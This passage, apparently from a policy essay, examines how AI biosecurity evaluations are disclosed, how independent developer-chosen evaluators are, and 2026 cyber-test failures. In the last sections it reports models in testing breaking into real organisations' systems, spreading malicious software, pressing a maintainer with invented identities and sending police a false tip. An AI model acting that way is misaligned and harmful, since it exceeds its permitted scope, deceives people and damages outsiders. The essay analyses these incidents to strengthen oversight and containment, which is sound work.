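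This is the best example of separating the hazards. DNA companies received the patch before the public learned of the weakness, and access to the most useful details stayed restricted. But the account comes mostly from Microsoft, and the patch protects only companies that install it. Esvelt estimated in 2018 that about a fifth of the DNA market did no screening. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) still described most screening as voluntary and uneven, though new American rules on DNA orders may improve this.

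The study is also an imperfect guide for chatbots, because companies can repair screening software but cannot make leaked laboratory advice any less useful.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI developers have proposed their own rules for deciding what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the material as follows:

| Tier | Who may see it | Items that normally belong there | Items whose tier may depend on the results |
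|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific field; broad methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers and intermediaries | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed interpretation of results; model enhancements |
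| Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, including government agencies where appropriate | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

In the public tier, a report would include one example question with the hazardous details removed, the amount of biology training any participants had, and the overall level of risk before and after safeguards. It would normally name the models, without drawing undue attention to one that readily gives hazardous answers.

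The middle tier holds the information an expert would need to check the work closely. This includes the detailed methods of uplift studies and full threat models, although the Forum would keep threat models for the gravest threats mostly private. "Model enhancements" are techniques that improve a model's performance in a test, such as extra training or software tools. The Forum acknowledges that many experts want developers to publish these, but it could not find enough agreement on publishing them. It suggests that developers might instead publish general principles or the number of hours they spent.

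Details of a weakness in the private tier could go to a wider audience after the developer fixes it or after a set period, such as 12 months. Training data that improved a model's performance in biology would stay private, as would confidential test sets.

The Forum's default is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so would create no information or attention hazard. This standard is sensible for an answer key, but applying it to everything puts the burden of proof on readers who want to know whether a safety claim is true.

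The Forum's member developers also have an interest in where it sets the limits on disclosure. The Forum cites both commercial and safety reasons for keeping some methods and training data from the public. Companies should not present trade secrets as biosecurity, even if they may be entitled to keep them. The "trusted networks" raise a similar problem, because the Forum does not say who decides which researchers to trust. An independent researcher outside the network could read a developer's main conclusion but could not examine most of the evidence for it.

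According to the Forum's document, some experts argue that developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This would reduce the problem, since the results contain little that would help an attacker if the claim is true. Outside specialists also need the details to notice when such a claim is false.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, start from what a reader needs in order to judge a test. The paper's eight authors include people from SecureBio, METR and GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. Their standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

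- **Threat relevance:** the danger the test addresses, the score that would raise or lower concern, and an example question.
- **Construction and marking:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers, and how the graders worked.
- **Elicitation:** the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools that testers used to get its best performance.
- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, statistical uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
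- **Comparison:** the scores and qualifications of human experts, or another baseline.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreement.

The paper's sample threat model shows how much detail the reporting standard requires. It describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, who would struggle with specialised laboratory techniques. This lets a reader judge whether a test is relevant without learning how to carry out an attack.

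STREAM and the Forum start from different positions, but both want an example question with sensitive parts removed, and neither wants developers to publish instructions for getting past safeguards. They disagree most about elicitation. STREAM asks for a public list of methods and gives full marks only for a detailed account, because a model's low score may mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The Forum would normally share such details only with trusted networks.

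McCaslin and colleagues propose an attestation for details too sensitive to publish. The developer shows the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. This is better than asking readers to trust the developer alone, and the report loses no marks for leaving the details out. But readers depend on the attester's independence and competence, and they still cannot look for mistakes themselves.

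The standard measures only the quality of reporting, so a thorough account of a bad test could score well. It also covers only benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift studies.

### Does hazard explain the missing details?

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, applied it to three reports published before it existed: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving an example question and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion. For any single test, Google's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable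 criteria and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23.

Many of the missing details would not have helped an attacker. Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, although other researchers had published human experts' scores on the same tests. Reed and colleagues added those scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Omitting these public scores did not improve biosecurity and made Gemini look less capable than it was.

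In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, so the new model seemed no better. OpenAI had used a format with one correct choice per question. On a harder format that SecureBio recommended, in which the model has to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The different results show why readers need to know how a test works. They do not show bad faith, because OpenAI disclosed its format and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

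Anthropic's report describes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. The danger of publishing such questions is a plausible reason to keep them secret, but a redacted example would have shown what kind of task the model was given.

Ho and Berg reviewed evaluations from eight laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025. Apart from the publicly described benchmarks, they found most evaluations so thinly documented that they could do little more than take the developers' word. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, but the report gave no indication of whether scores could exceed 100%, even though explaining the scale would not have helped an attacker.

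The review accepts that developers face real trade-offs over hazardous information but doubts that these are the full explanation. It points out that a laboratory may test or report too little because it wants to avoid the delays and restrictions that an alarming result would bring, but it offers no direct evidence that any laboratory did so. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had run biological tests. Information hazards do little to justify that, since a company can say that it ran a test without describing it.

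Both studies describe the first half of 2025, and reporting has changed since. Reed and colleagues thought it was becoming more detailed overall, but the change was uneven. Anthropic's account had grown from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, while OpenAI's had become shorter. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards on weak evidence, because it could not rule out the danger. Poor reporting is a reason to doubt a conclusion that a model is safe.

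### Has a published evaluation ever helped an attacker?

Neither the Forum's document nor Ho and Berg's review gives an example of an attacker who used a published AI evaluation. The closest precedents, Japan and al-Qaeda, concern public alarm about weapons and long predate today's chatbots.

The lack of a known attack that used information from outside tests does little to show that the tests are safe. Biological attacks are rare, attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas, and police or intelligence agencies may keep the evidence secret. Developers and testers have also withheld the most dangerous material, so there is almost no evidence of what would happen if they published it.

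A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that testers have published N evaluations, each has a probability p of helping an attacker, and investigators notice a fraction d of the cases. The probability that they have noticed none is

(1 − pd)ᴺ

With 100 evaluations and perfect detection, the chance of finding no cases falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that p is lower than that. If investigators notice only one case in ten, the limit rises to about 30%. The calculation also treats all evaluations alike, although a table of scores and an answer key plainly carry different risks.

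Researchers could get better evidence by adapting the design of the uplift trials. Every participant would work on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and have access to the internet and the same AI model, but only some would also receive published evaluation reports. If those participants chose more promising approaches or finished sooner, the reports would have helped them. Further groups could receive a redacted version or only the scores, to show which parts of the reports helped. Such a trial could not reproduce an attacker's motivation, and it would need to be much larger than the 2025 laboratory trial to detect a small effect.

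Developers could check whether suspicious requests increase after a report appears, and whether users copy its questions or prompts. They would have to separate attackers from journalists and curious readers, and they would miss anyone using an open-weight model on a private computer. Publishing similar reports on staggered dates would help distinguish a report's effect from that of other AI news. Governments could also record whether people arrested for planning biological or chemical attacks had read AI evaluations, and publish the totals without naming the documents.

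## Can evaluators chosen by the developer be independent?

If only vetted evaluators may run dangerous-capability tests, someone has to vet them, and at present that is usually the developer. A developer can reject one group for storing data carelessly and another for having written a hostile report, and outsiders may not be able to tell the two rejections apart.

A developer's choice of evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that ten competent groups would like to test a model, and that their estimates of its danger vary randomly around the true value. If the developer could predict those estimates perfectly and invited only the most lenient group, the published estimate would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too low. If it invited the four most lenient groups, their average would still be about 0.9 standard deviations too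 low. Real developers predict much less accurately. If the correlation between their predictions and the estimates were 0.5, both errors would be half as large.

Evaluators chosen by developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger that AI might automate AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. Although this is only one case, it counts against the simplest form of the worry, that a developer will drop any evaluator who criticises it.

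### Six parts of independence

An evaluator can be free in one respect and tied in another, so "is it independent?" is less useful than six narrower questions:

1. Who selects the organisation, and who selects the people it sends?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the evaluators see?
4. Whom may they interview?
5. Who can block publication?
6. Can the developer withdraw access?

A developer that may reject evaluators only on stated security grounds has much less influence over selection than one that may choose whomever it likes. Payment includes fees, free computing and the hope of future work. Access to documents and interviews matters because evaluators need some way to discover problems that the developer did not think to show them, or did not want to. Independence also depends on the grounds on which a developer may cut material from a report before publication, and on whether the evaluator may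 tell readers about the cuts. The possibility that the developer will withdraw access can also affect a report, since an evaluator that fears this may soften its criticism without being asked.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an evaluator can have extensive access to a model without full control over what it publishes. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Readers can take this into account, but they cannot know what METR would have written without the approval requirement.

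### From promise to contract

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies (embedded evaluation) and be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI also published principles for its assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these principles include time to fix findings before publication.

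The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

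Both companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposed remedy was to have employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make it harder for staff to speak to them in confidence. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but the information a company most wants to protect may also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risks.

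On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had laptops, office space and access to its internal systems, and that SecureBio would review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August risk report. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds details about contact with staff.

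On November 16 OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in analysing how they work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its pilot in unusual detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports the limits on that team's access.

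| Question | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic chose METR and SecureBio | OpenAI chose all four organisations, and must approve each person Transluce sends |
| Who pays? | METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies supply access and tokens | METR's policy is the same. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
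| What may they see? | METR: roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. SecureBio: more limited information, for a narrow review | Selected models, records and documents that bear on agreed questions |
| Whom may they interview? | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
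| Who can block publication? | METR: Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions. SecureBio: needs Anthropic's approval | Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Can access be withdrawn? | Anthropic grants it voluntarily | OpenAI grants it voluntarily, for six weeks (Transluce) or four months (Apollo) |

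### What the terms allow

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest in the table. METR can find things by looking around, and it can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. But Anthropic chose METR and can choose another evaluator next time. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

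Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to the same comparison because of the team's size. He told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and predicted that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week". Both men sell security services, and neither offered data. Krell is probably right that six people will leave a lot unread, so METR's silence on a subject should not reassure readers.

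SecureBio has the weakest publication rights at Anthropic, although it works on biological weapons risks. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Anthropic's stated reason for keeping approval rights is that new evaluators need time to learn about its models and build a working relationship, though the risk of publishing hazardous details might also justify such a rule for biology. SecureBio, however, had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. The rule is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's policy of giving developers no right to conceal unfavourable results.

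Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing. Anthropic could remove that incentive by setting criteria in advance, such as keeping data secure and meeting deadlines, that don't depend on what SecureBio concludes.

In Transluce's case, OpenAI can redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this right is much broader than Anthropic's, which covers only certain categories. Transluce has some protection. It can say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted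 findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and a new kind of misbehaviour may well appear first in a model of this kind. If it does, OpenAI and the board's committee will know about it, but Transluce will not be allowed to tell the public.

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

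A developer can influence a report without vetoing it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said that the main conclusions had not changed. Such assurances are of little use to readers unless evaluators give them routinely and in a form they can be held to. METR did something like this in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

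Money looks like the smallest problem in these arrangements. METR acknowledges the access and tokens it receives from companies on its *Featured Research* page, and Transluce discloses the costs that OpenAI covers. Goodfire's case is more complicated because OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi says the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying its assessor still raises doubts about how independent the assessment can be. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which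 could be used to address this.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

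The magazine Mother Jones made the broadest criticism, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. The lawsuit is a reason to check the magazine's claims, but its main objection, to OpenAI's control over what assessors examine, holds up. Transluce wrote in its announcement, three days before OpenAI's, that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. The objection to different terms is weaker, because an assessor who examines test results does not need the same access as one who monitors a training run. OpenAI says it bases access on what each evaluation needs.

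METR's agreement is a better test of that explanation, because METR had said what it needed. OpenAI will let it look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that this is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR now works under quite different terms at two companies, which shows how much the terms still depend on the developer.

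Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired also criticized the company, saying they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week, after Altman had promised much more. Both had seen the negotiations closely, though as former employees they may hold a grudge.

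According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing the three was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the company was right. But an employee who saw this happen may hesitate to speak candidly to an evaluator, even an authorised one. A right to interview staff is of little use if they fear for their jobs. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

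OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and says OpenAI intends to allow broader and deeper access in early 2027. Nathan Calvin, a critic of METR's narrow scope, accepted that the collaborations were a reasonable start.

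None of this means that the September promise has been kept. The first sign of how the arrangement works in practice was not encouraging. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on December 4 by the small outlet EconoTimes, quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite result. If the account is right, a developer can weaken an assessment without withdrawing access, by reading the agreed scope narrowly. However, Apollo's right to describe such limits in public is working as intended.

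### Standards, audits and registries

More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent checks, wide access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation by the companies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September promises independent reviews, and OpenAI cites it as one reason for its programme. But the accord gives no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews.

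The AI Evaluator Forum's published standard, AEF-1, could fill part of this gap by setting minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. One condition, which Charnock and colleagues quote, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the terms without piecing them together from announcements and leaks.

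A standard like this applies once a developer has agreed to an evaluation, so it does not directly restrict which evaluator the developer chooses. But if every serious evaluator refused to work below the minimum, a developer could not shop around for one willing to accept less. This requires evaluators to refuse consistently, which will be hard for a young organisation that needs access to establish itself.

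AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed something similar for whole audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's framework, which has 47 co-authors and defines four "AI Assurance Levels". MINT Research also reports an arrangement at Google in which the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", though this does not affect who is chosen as the evaluator.

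States can go further than a voluntary standard by making audits a legal duty. Illinois will require annual audits under its frontier AI law from 2028. A developer that falls out with one auditor will still have to be audited, so threatening to withdraw access becomes less effective. But a duty to have an audit does not by itself take the choice of auditor away from the developer. A developer that still hires its auditor is in a similar position to a company that hires and pays the accountants who check its books.

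California's public registry of AI auditors makes it easier for developers, customers and officials to find auditors, and for critics to notice when a developer always uses the same one. But by itself, the registry still lets developers choose the friendliest auditor on the list.

Combining the two ideas would move selection further from the developer than either does alone. The law would require an audit, and a public body would assign an auditor from the registry, perhaps at random among those with the right skills. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as a security failing or work for a rival, and someone else would rule on the objection. Fees could go through a common fund. Random assignment would remove the bias in the example of the ten groups, because nobody could choose the lenient ones. For biological weapons tests, there may be too few qualified auditors for random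 assignment to make much difference. A government body that assigns auditors may also have its own interest in the results.

These arrangements now largely omit discrimination. OpenAI's four assessors study alignment and safeguards, and SecureBio studies weapons. AEF-1's condition on access refers to whatever characteristics the evaluator is assessing, so it could cover a bias audit, but it does not require one. A registry could list people who audit hiring software as easily as people who audit frontier models. An Illinois audit would cover discrimination only to the extent that the law's duties do, and an audit of how a company manages catastrophic risks would not detect that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients.

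## What the failed cyber tests of 2026 show about vetted testers

The case for vetting depends on approved organisations running hazardous tests safely, and in 2026 two of them did not. During cyber evaluations run by UK AISI and by Irregular, a security company that four leading developers used, AI models attacked real companies and people unconnected to the tests. The Record notes that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a different kind of failure, because those models escaped an isolated environment, whereas at Irregular someone had left an outside connection open.

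### One test site, four developers

Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks and measures how well unreleased models can attack them. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data. Developers turn off their cyber filters for these tests.

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. All six runs involved Irregular's environment. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

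In the most serious attack, Claude Opus 4.7 reached passwords and several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the attacks. None of these models was a helpful-only version.

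On September 9 Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same testing partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Other customers had similar accidents. Meta said on August 5 that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the company's internal systems. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which its model attacked a real website because the address matched the name of a fictional target.

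Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May during a test run by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of the companies shared its name with a fictional target. Moon's (2026) *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

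Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular also said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google apparently had not yet done so. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having made disclosures by then, and notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

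Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Unlike the risk of a leak, which grows with the number of testers, the risk of this kind of accident grows with the number of runs, which vetting does not reduce.

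### The British tests

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were alert.

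The institute had provided internet access because a human attacker would have it. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this as models improved. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it had no live monitoring designed for the test. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which made the task seem impossible to solve without going out of bounds. But the model also misbehaved in other runs with the correct instructions.

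The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, but does not mention warning other testers. A private warning on July 23 might have led the institute to check its own test before anything went wrong.

### New conditions for test sites

Anthropic resumed its internal cyber evaluations first and had resumed external ones by August 31. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

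- **Isolation:** run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- **Trial runs:** have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, offline and under close human supervision.
- **Solvable tasks:** confirm that each task has a legitimate solution, because models often look for other routes when it does not.
- **Clear limits:** tell the model which targets and actions are out of bounds, as an instruction and not merely as a description of the environment.
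- **Live monitoring:** watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator have to work out whether they can reliably stop a run that exceeds its limits.

These conditions address every failure that Anthropic and the institute have described. Their weakness is that evaluators check their own sites, and Anthropic does not mention outside inspections. Contracts may leave another gap. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that they cover a particular job but not the tester's underlying systems. If the tester discovers a fault three months later, it may be unable to tell the customer which runs were affected. The commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a record of its configuration.

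UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests.

Experts had started working on common rules before these failures became public. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and on workshops held between October and December 2025. After the incidents, an August 7 letter from politicians, published by Blunt Rochester's Senate office (2026), called for firmer measures: federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents.

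On October 16, CAISI, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes them. Under the practices, operators should let a model reach only approved network addresses, test their monitors, and start or resume work only when senior leaders accept the risk. Outside auditors should assess the controls. Operators should also share details of incidents and near misses with the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as they can.

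This is the closest thing to a common American standard, but test sites don't have to follow it. Australia's government has published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the 499 signatories of an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that countries also need a shared record of incidents and near misses, so that organisations can learn about faults that others have found.

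### Fewer sites or more scrutiny

Supporters of restriction can argue that such tests belong at fewer, better-secured sites. If a professional security company can leave a connection open by mistake, so can a lone researcher. UK AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of the alert, and Anthropic found old incidents because it had kept its transcripts. An unvetted tester might have no security team to notice a problem and no good records.

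Every additional test site with access to unreleased models also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

But concentrating tests in a few places also lets one tester's mistakes affect several developers, as Irregular's did with four competing developers that all used it. The four developers' approval of Irregular did not amount to four independent checks of its systems. OpenAI and Anthropic continue to work with the company, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. This may be sensible, since Irregular now knows what went wrong, but it also keeps them dependent on the same tester.

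Supporters of openness can point out that approval did not prevent the failures and that the public often learned about them months later:

| Test | When models reached real systems | When the public learned | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | January; April onwards | September 9; July 30 | Anthropic's review, which followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google's model at Irregular | May | September 18 | A Wall Street Journal report |
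| Meta's model at Irregular | Before August | August 5 | A report by The Information |
| UK AISI's test | July 25 to 28 | August 4 | The institute's own security alert |

Slow detection and slow disclosure are different problems. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents within a week of finding them, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to the company published by Casar's House office, members of Congress argue that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair because Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta's problem was disclosure, since the company confirmed its incident only after journalists had reported it (Fortune, 2026).

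Wider access to the models would probably not have fixed either problem, because the fault was inside Irregular's private test environment, where nobody with an ordinary chatbot account could have seen it. The incidents are good evidence for faster disclosure and independent inspections of test sites, but give little reason to let more people use models with the filters off.

### The missing comparison

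Nobody gave large numbers of unvetted people the same models with the same safeguards removed, so these cases cannot show whether vetting made the tests safer. They also give no failure rate for vetted testers in general, because incidents become public only when an organisation looks for them and publishes what it finds. METR reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no attacks on outsiders, but other testers may not have looked.

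Even the known rates are hard to compare. UK AISI's rate was more than 800 times Irregular's upper estimate, but the institute had deliberately given its models internet access and set them a different task, so the gap does not measure how careful each tester was.

Developers' own cyber tests have been no safer than those run by outside evaluators. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test that OpenAI ran itself. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to break into or interfere with American government websites during evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* also reports that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic has since dropped some of these evaluations and moved others offline. Restricting cyber tests to developers would therefore not make the tests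 safe.

These failures are also weak evidence against letting unvetted researchers test public chatbots. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, its broadly available model, would have blocked the three incidents it initially disclosed. The danger came mainly from combining capable models, weakened safeguards and an internet connection.

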